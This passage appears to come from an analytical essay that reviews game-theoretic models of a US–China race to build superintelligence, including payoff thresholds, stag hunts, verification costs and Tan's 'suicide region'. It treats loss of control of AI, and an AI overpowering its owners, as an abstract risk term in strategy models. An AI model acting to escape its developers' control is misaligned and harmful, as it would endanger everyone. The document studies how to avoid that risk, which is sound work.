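On this scale, losing a winner-takes-all race to a rival that keeps control of its AI is worth 0. A government with a C of 1 would be indifferent between that defeat and a coin toss between safe victory and loss of control. To avoid the same defeat, a government with a C of 9 would accept at most a 10 per cent chance of losing control, and one with a C of 99 at most 1 per cent.

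The multiple, C, also depends on the choice of zero point. Suppose that, compared with today, a government values winning at 250, subordination at −250 and loss of control at −1,250. Loss of control is then five times as bad as winning is good, so C is 5. Measured from subordination, as in Roussel and colleagues' winner-takes-all case, winning is worth 500 and loss of control −1,000, so C is 2. The government's preferences are the same in both cases, so anyone who borrows a value of C for another model has to check which outcome is set to zero in that model.

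Stating a multiple at least makes the assumption explicit. But there is no evidence about which multiple a real government would choose. There is also no obvious upper limit, though an unlimited loss would outweigh every other term, however unlikely it was.

### What people pay to stay alive

Economists can estimate the size of the loss from people's behaviour, because people regularly trade money against small risks of death. US agencies use a value of about $10 million per life when they write safety rules. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this value to AI. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, more than a year's national income per person. For some 340 million Americans, that comes to $34 trillion, without counting future generations. This is more than McKinsey's estimate of what AI of every kind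 could be worth to the whole world in a year.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, works out how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for growth. Suppose that each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction. (Jones calls the risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to illustrate the trade-off.) A year of life for an average American is worth about $250,000, and a year's consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. The first year of AI therefore costs 1 per cent of 6, or 6 per cent of consumption, and brings a gain of 10 per cent:

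**0.10 > 0.01 × 6**

Society should go ahead with the gamble at first. But as people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more. Once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, the loss equals the gain and the gamble is no longer worth taking.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption. The first case assumes that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, which economists call log utility. The value of a year of life then rises with the natural logarithm of consumption. That value has to rise from 6 to 10, so consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10 per cent a year, this takes 40 years. The chance of surviving a 1 per cent annual risk for that long is e^(−0.4), or 67 per cent, so the best policy in this case is to accept a one in three chance of extinction.

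Most people would balk at that, and modest changes to the assumptions overturn it. One change is to assume that satisfaction has an upper limit, however much people consume. In one version, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. This value reaches 10, the level at which society should stop, when c is about 1.57. That happens after four and a half years, by which time society has run a 4 per cent risk. If utility is instead kept logarithmic and the annual risk doubles to 2 per cent, the first year brings an expected loss of 12 per cent against a gain of 10 per cent, so society should not start.

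Jones finds an exception when AI also cures diseases and lengthens lives. Additional years of life do not lose value as additional consumption does, so large risks can become acceptable even to cautious people.

Under this method, poorer people should accept bigger gambles for extra consumption because they have more to gain from it. Since the average person in China consumes less than the average American, the two governments could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether the risk was worth taking. Jones's model also contains no rival. In it, a society that stops using AI is safe, but if the United States stopped while China continued, it would give up the growth and still face part of the risk. The only benefit in the model is consumption, which leaves out the value of dominance and of independence from a foreign power.

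### Is extinction always worse than subordination?

A state could rank the outcomes without assigning them numbers. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with a payoff of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 when both race and 0 for holding back alone. The order alone determines which game the states are playing, but the sizes of the gaps between payoffs also affect what they should do. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the order would be the same, but that chance would have to be more than one in two.

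Katzke and Futerman assume that states want above all to survive as states, so total subjection to an enemy and human extinction rank equally as the worst outcomes. In their hypothetical example, the United States believes it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling a superintelligence if it races to build one, which leaves a 10 per cent chance of the worst case. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one and either dominate the United States or lose control of the superintelligence. The United States therefore races, even though doing so risks human extinction.

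The United States might still choose to race even if it considers extinction worse than subjection. Suppose China would also lose control one time in ten. The 20 per cent then consists of 18 percentage points of subjection and 2 of extinction. Racing adds 8 points to the risk of extinction and removes 18 from the risk of subjection, so the United States should still race unless it thinks extinction is more than 2.25 times as bad as subjection.

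Extinction may seem obviously worse than conquest for everybody, since the dead lose everything the conquered lose and their lives as well. A conquered country can also hope to regain its freedom. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton on the fear that the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Jones's method gives the same ranking, provided that life under the rival is still worth living. Roussel and colleagues build the ranking into their scale, on which a safe defeat is always worth at least 0 and loss of control is always worth less than 0.

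Most leaders who care about their citizens probably consider extinction worse than rule by an enemy, but a threat has to work on the particular leaders it is aimed at, and some may disagree. A dictator who expects a victorious enemy to execute them will die either way and may not care much about anyone else. Some people sincerely prefer death to life under a regime they hate. Nuclear-armed states already accept some risk, though not a certainty, of mass death to avoid conquest. Loss of control may also fall short of extinction. The researchers' survey included permanent disempowerment, which a leader might consider no worse than permanent rule by an enemy.

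### A disaster that strikes both sides

The loss from a bombed datacentre falls on the state that built it, so a state can avoid that loss by not racing. But if a racing state loses control of its AI, this can also kill the citizens of states that never raced.

Suppose that any state that wins by rushing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, which would be a disaster for both rivals, and that a state that holds back still wins a fifth of the time, safely. If the rival races regardless, the chance of disaster is 15 per cent if the state also races and 12 per cent if it holds back. With the disaster valued at −1,000, holding back reduces the state's expected loss by 30. Now suppose instead that racing carries a 15 per cent chance of a loss of 1,000 that falls only on the state that races. Holding back avoids that risk entirely and reduces the expected loss by 150, so the incentive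 is five times as large even though the probability and the size of the loss are the same. If holding back does not change the chance of a shared disaster, the possibility of disaster does not affect the state's choice.

States also have reason to take too much risk with other people's lives. Americans make up about 4 per cent of the world's population, so a US government that considered only its own citizens would ignore 96 per cent of the deaths its project might cause. Jones sees the same problem with AI companies, whose actions impose huge harms and risks on outsiders, and raises the idea of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

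On the other hand, a shared danger gives rivals a reason to help each other. The United States may gain if sanctions damage China's AI industry, but it loses too if China loses control of a superintelligence. It therefore has a selfish reason to want Chinese AI to be safe, and might even share safety research. But sharing could strengthen the rival, because research on controlling AI can also make it more useful.

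### When a bigger prize brings bigger dangers

Katzke and Futerman argue that the prize and the danger, so far counted separately, are linked. They accept the usual assumptions behind racing, that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this, and try to show that racing is dangerous if those assumptions hold.

If a US superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to stop the project before it was finished. A nuclear strike would invite destruction, but Chinese leaders might hope to contain a cyberattack or a conventional attack on datacentres and chip factories. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might escape this danger and reject them all. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no Chinese project to fear. The United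 States might hide its project, but its datacentres and energy use would reveal it. Or China might refrain from attacking because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither country had time for safety.

Loss of control becomes more harmful on the same assumptions, because an AI able to defeat every army could also defeat its owner's. It also becomes more likely, because a decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in ability. Methods that controlled the previous system may fail on the new one, and there would be little time to invent others.

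Jones similarly remarks that AI seems most likely to threaten humanity in the cases where it would bring the greatest benefits. An analyst who estimates the benefits and the risk separately can therefore get the wrong answer. Suppose a state is sure it would finish first and considers two futures equally likely. If progress is gradual, a win is worth 100 and there is a 2 per cent chance of a disaster worth −1,000. If progress is sudden, a win is worth 1,000, but there is a 20 per cent chance of a disaster worth −5,000. Racing is worth 78 in the gradual future and −200 in the sudden one, an average of −61. If the analyst instead averages each estimate across the two futures first, a win is worth 550 and there is an 11 per cent chance of a disaster worth −3,000, so racing appears to be worth about 160.

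The argument about war is weaker than the one about control, partly because governments may not share the same beliefs. The United States might race because it expects China to recognise the prize later, or China might build advanced AI for its economy without seeking dominance. In either case, one side could race while the other saw no reason to attack. Even a frightened rival will attack only if it thinks the attack would work and the war would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the states that had fallen behind regularly ended up fighting, but the players did not face the destruction that governments would risk in a real war.

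The link with loss of control depends on the jump being sudden. Sytsma's simulations show a slower route, in which a small economic lead compounds over two decades. That would leave more time to work on control, which could make losing it less likely. But it would also give rivals years to see what was coming, which could raise the risk that they step in. Katzke and Futerman expect rivals to step in, so they consider this route less likely.

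Katzke and Futerman's conclusion that a state does better under mutual restraint than by racing alone also depends on what states want. A state that wants only security gains nothing by racing when its rival has agreed not to, so even a small added risk of war or loss of control is reason enough not to race. If it wants dominance for its own sake, it has to weigh that risk against the dominance it could gain. Katzke and Futerman say that advocates of racing are defending themselves and not seeking hegemony, but they also quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calling for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A Chinese planner could reasonably doubt that a country with that aim would be content with security.

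## Models in which fear of disaster can stop a race

Two governments may both fear an AI that nobody controls and still race, because each expects the other to take the risk anyway. Several models address how bad the disaster must be before both would hold back without any threat. Their thresholds differ, and a model by Tan reaches the opposite result.

### Skill, safety and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the first formal model of the problem. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses how much effort to put into safety, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). A team's score is its skill minus its safety effort, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety effort is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance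 of causing a disaster.

Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Losing to a rival's successful AI is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that cuts its safety effort slightly has a better chance of taking the prize from a rival, but it also runs more risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when each of n teams chooses a safety effort of:

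**µ/(en)**

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With a µ of 1, two bitter enemies each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If their enmity is halved, they choose complete safety. Five bitter enemies would each choose 0.2 and face an 80 per cent chance of disaster. A higher µ makes the race safer, because skill then decides the result and teams gain little by cutting corners.

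Knowledge of the competition usually makes this race more dangerous. For two teams that are bitter enemies, with a µ of 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows anyone's skill, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each also knows the other's. In the last case, the leader skimps on safety whenever it sees a rival close behind. Openness meant to build trust could therefore make a race more reckless if the agreement failed.

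Armstrong and colleagues never let a disaster be worse than the worst defeat, a limit that the later models remove.

### When first place is not worth the danger

Abraham and colleagues give two equal countries a choice between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. One of them is certain to build AGI. As before, coming first is worth A and coming second B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which is easiest to think of as the expected loss from the danger this creates. For example, a c of 16 could stand for a 2 per cent chance of a disaster worth −800.

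Suppose the rival stays at the baseline. A country that does the same can expect 0.5A + 0.5B. If it accelerates, it can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. Accelerating therefore changes its payoff by:

**(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c**

If the rival accelerates, a country gets xA + (1 − x)B − c by staying at the baseline and 0.5A + 0.5B − c by accelerating too. The cost c is the same in both cases, so accelerating brings a gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is always positive. In this model, a country whose rival accelerates will therefore accelerate too, however bad the disaster would be.

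Fear of disaster can change a country's choice only if its rival is cautious. If c is smaller than (0.5 − x)(A − B), accelerating is better whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, each country prefers caution as long as the other is cautious, so the game is a coordination game. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the threshold for c is 0.2 × 80 = 16. The table gives one country's payoffs on either side of that threshold.

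| What the countries do | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| This country accelerates alone | 66 | 46 |
| The rival accelerates alone | 34 | 14 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

Mutual acceleration is still an equilibrium past the switch point, so restraint is not guaranteed. A country should hold back only if it thinks the probability of its rival holding back exceeds 16/c, which is 53 per cent when c is 30 and 16 per cent when c is 100. This threshold falls as the shared danger grows, but it never reaches zero.

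If c is too small to stop a race on its own, the threat of a penalty can make up the difference. When c is 10, a country with a cautious rival gains only 6 by accelerating, so an expected penalty above 6 would deter it. If the rival is accelerating, the penalty must exceed 16, so here too a country weakens its own threat by racing.

The harm from a disaster cancels out only because Abraham and colleagues assume that one reckless country is as dangerous as two. They list this among the assumptions that later work could change. If a second racer added to the danger, fear of disaster would give a country some reason to hold back even if its rival raced.

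### Racing over many rounds

Governments can also change course before AGI arrives. In a second version of the model, Abraham and colleagues divide the race into rounds. In each round there is a probability p that nobody builds AGI, in which case both countries earn an interim return from ordinary AI and play again. Let m be how much more a country earns per round when both are cautious than when it accelerates alone. If each country must choose one pace and keep to it, mutual caution is stable when:

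**m > ((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c]**

If c is 10 and the other numbers stay the same, the part in square brackets is 6. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, p is 0.9 and m needs to be only about 0.67. The returns along the way matter more when AGI is further off.

Those returns could be higher for caution, if customers prefer safer products, but they could just as easily be higher for faster development. When c is 20, a country with a cautious rival would hold back in the one-shot game, but in the repeated game with a p of 0.9, it would accelerate if this earned it an extra 0.5 a round.

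Restraint becomes much easier if each country can react to what the other does. Suppose both are cautious until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. The threat is believable because accelerating is always the best reply to a rival that accelerates. The first to accelerate gains better odds only if AGI arrives before the other side responds, which has probability 1 − p. If interim returns are the same at any pace, caution is stable when c exceeds (1 − p) × 16. When p is 0.9, this threshold is 1.6, a tenth of the one-shot figure.

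A round is in effect the time it takes to discover cheating and respond. If AGI has a 1 per cent chance of arriving each month, a country that can respond within a month needs a c of only 0.16 for caution to be stable. If responding takes a year, it needs a c of about 1.8. Even this may be too low, because the model assumes that a secret sprint does not make AGI arrive sooner.

In Root's model, too, the United States and China can cooperate only when they face a shared danger. In the basic version of the game, both would gain most from cooperating, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes make things worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only once Root adds accumulating risks, such as misuse and misaligned AI.

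### How bad the disaster has to be

The model by Roussel and colleagues puts numbers on the size of disaster that would make a pause rational. They think governments' perception of that size is rising. A winner that raced faces the 15 per cent risk described earlier, while a state that pauses adds no risk but can still win. The expected payoff for either state is:

**P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′v − (1 − s′)C]**

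Here s is the state's own level of safety and s′ is its rival's. Each equals 1 if that state pauses and 0.85 if it races. As before, a safe win is worth 1 and loss of control is worth −C. A safe defeat is worth v, or 0 when the winner takes everything. Only the winner's level of safety affects the chance of disaster.

If equal states make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds by e^b, where e is now the mathematical constant (about 2.72) and b is (1 − s)/σ. Roussel and colleagues call σ technological uncertainty. When σ is 0.1, b is 1.5 and the odds rise from 1 to 1 to about 4.5 to 1, which is an 82 per cent chance of winning. These are the results for equal states in a winner-takes-all race:

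| This state | Its rival | Chance that this state wins safely | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 50.0% | 0% |
| Races | Pauses | 69.5% | 12.3% |
| Pauses | Races | 18.2% | 12.3% |
| Races | Races | 42.5% | 15.0% |

If the rival pauses, racing raises the chance of a safe win by 19.5 percentage points and the chance of disaster by 12.3 points. Pausing is therefore better if disaster is more than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If the rival races, pausing lowers the chance of a safe win by about 24 points and the chance of disaster by less than 3, because the rival will probably win and may lose control of its own AI. Pausing is then better only if disaster is more than about 8.9 times as bad as winning is good.

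The same comparison gives the thresholds for unequal states. Let P be a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice. If its rival pauses, the state should pause too when:

**C > (1 − v)(1 − P)(1 − e^(−b))/(1 − s) − 1**

If its rival races, it should pause only when:

**C > s(1 − v)(1 − P)(e^b − 1)/(1 − s) − 1**

Both thresholds fall as the value of a safe defeat rises. If that value is 0.3 instead of 0, the thresholds for equal states are about 0.8 and 5.9.

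Doubling σ to 0.2 also lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. Racing then raises the chance of beating a rival that pauses to only 68 per cent, so it adds less than 8 points to the chance of a safe victory and 10 points to the chance of disaster. A state that pauses while its rival races also has a better chance of winning than it did with the smaller σ. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formula one of the two states always builds it, so σ is closer to a measure of luck. The more the race depends on luck, the less a state gains by cutting corners, much as a high µ discourages recklessness in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

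The 15 per cent risk affects the thresholds in two ways, because it sets both how dangerous racing is and how much speed it brings. With a 5 per cent risk and a σ of 0.1, the thresholds become about 2.9 and 5.2. A state is then more tempted to race against a rival that pauses, because racing is less dangerous, but it has less to fear from pausing against a rival that races, because that rival is slower. A technology that was both fast and fairly safe to rush would be harder to restrain than under either set of numbers.

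### Equals, leaders and laggards

Roussel and colleagues sort the possible outcomes into four "worlds". In the winner-takes-all example with equal states and σ = 0.1, Preemption occurs when C is below 1.6, and both states race. Trust occurs when C is between 1.6 and 8.9, and mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. Safe Harmony occurs when C is above 8.9, and each state pauses whatever the other does.

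In the Trust game, the confidence a state needs in its rival before pausing varies widely with C. If C is 2, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 79 per cent likely to do the same. If C is 5, a 20 per cent chance is enough. Two governments could therefore agree that they are in a coordination game and still race, if C were only slightly above the point where pausing becomes stable.

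The fourth world, Subversion, appears when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. Once C is above about 1.4, the leader will pause even if its rival races, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard has a 12 per cent chance of winning if both pause and a 38 per cent chance if it races while the leader pauses, so it keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6. Between those two values, the leader pauses while the laggard races. If the United States were this far ahead, China would be the one racing, and further American restraint would not stop it.

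The laggard's hostility also matters. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of a race between states, a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Subversion is therefore a danger mainly when the laggard is both a serious competitor and desperate not to lose.

### The stag-hunt threshold

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* answers people who think an agreement to stop is impossible. It quotes Hunter Ash, who argued on social media that a state can retaliate after a nuclear attack but not after its rival has switched on a superintelligence. On this view, deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

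In the post's model, nothing happens if neither side builds a superintelligence, and each side values that at 0. Winning is worth W, doom is worth −D, and whoever wins has a probability q of losing control. A state that builds while its rival holds back can expect (1 − q)W − qD. This is worse than nothing, and a mutual pause is stable, when:

**q > W/(W + D)**

The threshold is 50 per cent only if doom is as bad as winning is good, and it falls to 10 per cent if doom is nine times as bad. The post considers nine a conservative multiple and notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk of doom at 10 per cent or more.

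The harm from losing does not appear in the formula, because a state that builds alone cannot lose. The post is therefore right that fear of defeat never turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but that fear can still decide whether the pause happens. Suppose q, the chance of disaster, is 20 per cent, and D, the harm from disaster, is nine times W, the value of winning. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a state should pause if it sees at least a 44 per cent chance that its rival will. If losing is five times as bad, that chance has to be at least 71 per cent. So Ash's worry is still a reason for distrust, although the 50 per cent figure does not hold.

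At a 15 per cent risk, the post's formula requires doom to be about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good, compared with 1.6 for Roussel and colleagues. Most of the difference comes from the zero point, which is the present in the post and defeat on Roussel and colleagues' winner-takes-all scale. Because the post also assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good, its 5.7 becomes 2.3 on their scale. The rest of the difference arises because a lone builder always wins in the post, while Roussel and colleagues' racer can lose to a rival that paused. If their racer always beat a paused rival, their threshold would also be 2.3.

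The three models therefore test a mutual pause in much the same way, by whether a better chance of winning is worth the added danger. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses this test to assess whether states would defect from an AI agreement. The models differ more when a state's rival is already racing.

| Model | A mutual pause is stable if | Pausing against a racing rival is better if |
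|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | c > (0.5 − x)(A − B) | Never |
| Roussel and colleagues (equal states, winner takes all, σ = 0.1) | C > 1.6 | C > 8.9 |
| *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* | q > W/(W + D) | Never |

In the post, a state that pauses leaves its rival to build the only superintelligence, with the same chance of doom as if both had raced. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses might still win, and would then do so safely, so its caution reduces the danger a little. The post is more realistic if pausing means stopping all work on advanced AI, and the model is more realistic if it means slowing down for safety checks.

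### Rivals that can respond

States choose only once in Roussel and colleagues' model and in the post's, and in Abraham and colleagues' model they can change pace only between rounds. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, and in most of the model it becomes more likely as that gap widens. The firms care only about profits, which a disaster would end, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

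Of racing and keeping pace with safety, only racing is an equilibrium when risk is low. Both are equilibria when risk is intermediate, and racing no longer is when risk is high. A leader can do more to limit the danger here than in Abraham and colleagues' model, because the danger depends on the most advanced system in existence. If the leader stops, the danger stops growing until the follower catches up.

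Firms that pace themselves to match safety research grow more slowly. Suppose their profits would grow by 4 per cent a year if both raced, and safety research moves at half their top speed. Pacing would reduce growth to 2 per cent, so both firms would be worse off racing than pacing if racing added a risk equivalent to more than a 2 per cent chance of disaster a year. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. Yet even if safety research advanced almost as fast as the firms could, racing would remain an equilibrium if the risk were low enough.

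Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm's rival can see its new system only after release, the firm can build a larger lead before the rival reacts, and Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer this delay, the more attractive cheating becomes. Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals usually increased the danger, but the teams in their model had no agreement to protect. States need to see each other's progress to keep a pause, but once they have given up on one, they might be safer not knowing how close the race is.

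### Paying for verification

Abraham and colleagues say that cooperation would need reliable ways to check what the other country is doing, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of verification could prevent a pause. Neither model includes the cost of checking or the chance that it fails. The post calls verification the hard part but also leaves it out of the payoffs.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a pause can last only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. The amount of monitoring needed depends on how long a country has to respond to a secret project before the project changes the balance of power.

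In Gan's example, one country starts six months behind and gets about 81 per cent of its initial progress from techniques that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, and a secret project could use it. After two years, the follower could catch up in 5.7 months. Monitoring becomes too expensive once the response time falls below about 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

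Cooperation could last for 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but there would be no agreement if it cost twice as much. Joint commitments to safety research extend the original period to 25.5 months. Even the longest of these periods is far shorter than the five-year pause in Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to stop at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the exact durations mean little. The underlying problem would remain with other numbers as long as computing power kept growing, and an agreement that also limited the supply of chips would presumably last longer.

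Deterrence is even harder between closely matched countries. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A government that wants a pause might therefore do better to seek one while it has a clear lead.

Quicker detection leaves less time to profit from cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that if states could verify compliance almost in real time, a cheating state would have to complete any decisive action quickly, perhaps within hours. Such systems do not exist yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that they need political will and a long period of testing, and recommends starting before an agreement is in sight. It also predicts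 that several imperfect methods could together make an effective system, even against a state determined to evade them.

### A third racer

The three models with thresholds contain only two countries. In Abraham and colleagues' version, one accelerating country is enough to impose the full loss c on everyone, so adding a third that refuses to hold back removes the deterrent effect of c on the other two. Suppose c is 30, which should be enough for restraint between two countries that trust each other. If the third accelerates, both lose 30 whatever they do, so the loss no longer affects their decisions. As long as each still cares about beating the other, they are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

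This exaggerates the harm a weak outsider could do. A country with little chance of building AGI would add little danger, so the other two would still get most of the benefit of avoiding disaster if they stopped racing. Outsiders matter more as they become more capable, so an agreement that works between the United States and China today might fail if a third country, or a company that neither government controlled, approached the frontier. Roussel and colleagues likewise expect additional players to leave less room for a pause, citing Armstrong and colleagues' finding that more teams usually mean more risk.

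Modeling the people who run the two states, rather than the states themselves, could also change the result. Roussel and colleagues give the example of an American governing party that faces a presidential election every four years and may make short-term choices that harm the country in the long run. A party that expected to lose office for falling behind China could find racing worthwhile even when C was high enough that the country as a whole would prefer a pause.

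## Models in which higher stakes do not restrain a race

In the model by Abraham and colleagues, fear of disaster cannot restrain a country whose rival is already racing. Tan (2026) bases the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* on that situation and concludes that a bigger disaster would not slow the race. Tan released the first version in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026.

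### Leading and following

Tan's game has two states that can each deploy AGI, meaning put it into use. The game ends when one of them does. That state is the leader and the other is the follower. Their payoffs depend on five quantities:

- V, the value of a safe AGI;
- S, the follower's share of that value, which is close to 0 if the winner takes everything;
- π, the chance that the AGI is safe;
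- D, the cost of a disaster to each state;
- I, the leader's cost of deploying.

Tan sets π at 1 − e^(−λt), where t is the time spent on safety research and λ is how fast that research progresses. More time makes the AGI safer, but each extra year helps less than the one before.

The leader can expect:

**(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I**

The follower can expect:

**SπV − (1 − π)D**

A disaster hurts the follower as much as the leader, so (1 − π)D appears in both lines. Subtracting the second line from the first removes it and leaves (1 − 2S)πV − I. A state would therefore rather lead than follow when:

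**V > I/((1 − 2S)π)**

D has dropped out, which Tan calls the cancellation effect. This happens even if the two states do not fear disaster equally, because each compares only its own two payoffs.

Suppose an AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and a safe one is worth 25, all of which goes to the state that wins the race. Deploying it lowers the winner's payoff by 10. If a disaster would lower each state's payoff by 100, leading is worth 20 − 20 − 10, or −10, and following is worth −20, so leading is better by 10. If a disaster would lower each state's payoff by 1,000, leading is worth −190 and following −200, so leading is still better by 10.

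The probability of disaster still matters, because a state gets no prize from an unsafe AGI. With an 80 per cent chance of safety, a state prefers to lead once AGI is worth more than 12.5, and with a 40 per cent chance, once it is worth more than 25. The threshold rises only because the state is less likely to get the prize, and it would rise by the same amount if a failed AGI harmed nobody.

### The suicide region

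In the example, a state deploys even though it expects to lose 10 by doing so. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region". It begins at the preemption threshold, the value above which a state would rather lead than follow. It ends at the survival threshold, where the leader breaks even:

**V = (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π)**

D does appear here, so a larger disaster raises the upper end of the region and leaves the lower end where it was.

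| | Disaster costs each state 100 | Disaster costs each state 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's payoff if AGI is worth 25 | −10 | −190 |
| Follower's payoff if AGI is worth 25 | −20 | −200 |
| Preemption threshold | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Survival threshold | 37.5 | 262.5 |

The region is wider because the AGI has to be worth much more before deploying it is a good bet. States still deploy at the same point as before.

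Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, derives the condition for the region to exist, D > IS/((1 − 2S)(1 − π)). This replaces a condition in Tan's draft that does not follow from the two thresholds. If the follower gets nothing, the region exists however small the disaster is. In the example, if the follower gets a tenth of the value, the size of the disaster, D, must exceed 6.25.

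A state that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's has a further reason to hurry, which Tan calls the saviour premium. If the state thinks its own AGI is 80 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 per cent, letting the rival go first adds 10 percentage points to the chance of disaster. If a disaster is a loss of 100, avoiding that extra risk is worth 10. This covers the cost of deploying, so the state would deploy an AGI of any positive value. In this case, a greater fear of disaster makes the state hurry more. Tan cites Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as developers who have justified their work in roughly this way.

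### If neither state deploys

Tan compares leading with following, but neither state has to deploy. If both wait, each gets 0, which is better than the −10 from leading or the −20 from following. A state that trusted its rival to wait would therefore wait too.

Suppose that if both states rush, each has an even chance of leading. Each then has an expected payoff of −15, which is still better than following. Both waiting and both rushing are equilibria, so inside the suicide region the states are playing a stag hunt. The size of the disaster, D, now affects the choice strongly. If D is 100, a state should wait if it thinks the chance that its rival will wait is above one in three. If D is 1,000, a chance of about 3 per cent is enough. D cancels out only when a state is certain that its rival will deploy.

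A truce could still unravel. If a disaster means a loss of 100, deploying becomes worthwhile once AGI is worth 37.5, even against a rival that is waiting. A state that expects its rival to deploy at that point would rather deploy first, when AGI is worth 37, and lose 0.4 than follow and lose 20. The rival can foresee this and deploy earlier still, and by the same reasoning both states keep moving deployment earlier, towards the point where AGI is worth 12.5.

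This reasoning applies only if AGI can become valuable enough for one state to break the truce. If a disaster means a loss of 1,000, deploying against a waiting rival isn't worthwhile until AGI is worth 262.5. If AGI could never be worth more than 200, the truce would have no obvious end point from which to unravel. The prospect of a big enough disaster could then restrain both states. Safety research during the truce would lower the break-even point, but it would also make deployment less dangerous.

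### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Tan contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff. In the nuclear case, V is the value of a successful first strike, π is the chance that it destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, and D is the damage from retaliation. A state that does not strike survives, so waiting is worth 0. Striking first is worthwhile only when:

**V > (I + (1 − π)D)/π**

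If a strike costs 10 and has a 10 per cent chance of success, victory has to be worth more than 1,000 to justify the strike when retaliation for a failed attempt would cost 100, and more than 9,100 when it would cost 1,000. The threshold rises with the damage from retaliation, as the usual theory of deterrence predicts.

This formula is the same as the survival threshold in a winner-takes-all AI race. The two cases differ only in the value of waiting, which is 0 in the nuclear standoff and −(1 − π)D in the AI race. Tan's explanation is that nobody could retaliate against the owner of a working AGI, and that waiting gives no protection if the leader's AGI fails. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, published a short policy version of the argument, *Nuclear fallacy*, which says that mutually assured destruction becomes "merely a baseline condition" of the race.

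The two calculations also make different assumptions about the rival, which holds its fire in the nuclear case and deploys in the AI case. A nuclear state would gain little by waiting if it were sure of being attacked, and a state developing AI would have no reason to deploy below the survival threshold if it were sure its rival would wait. The threat of retaliation gives a nuclear state good reason to expect its rival to wait. A threat of sabotage might do the same in the AI race, and *Against racing to AGI* points out that mutual deterrence slows both sides down.

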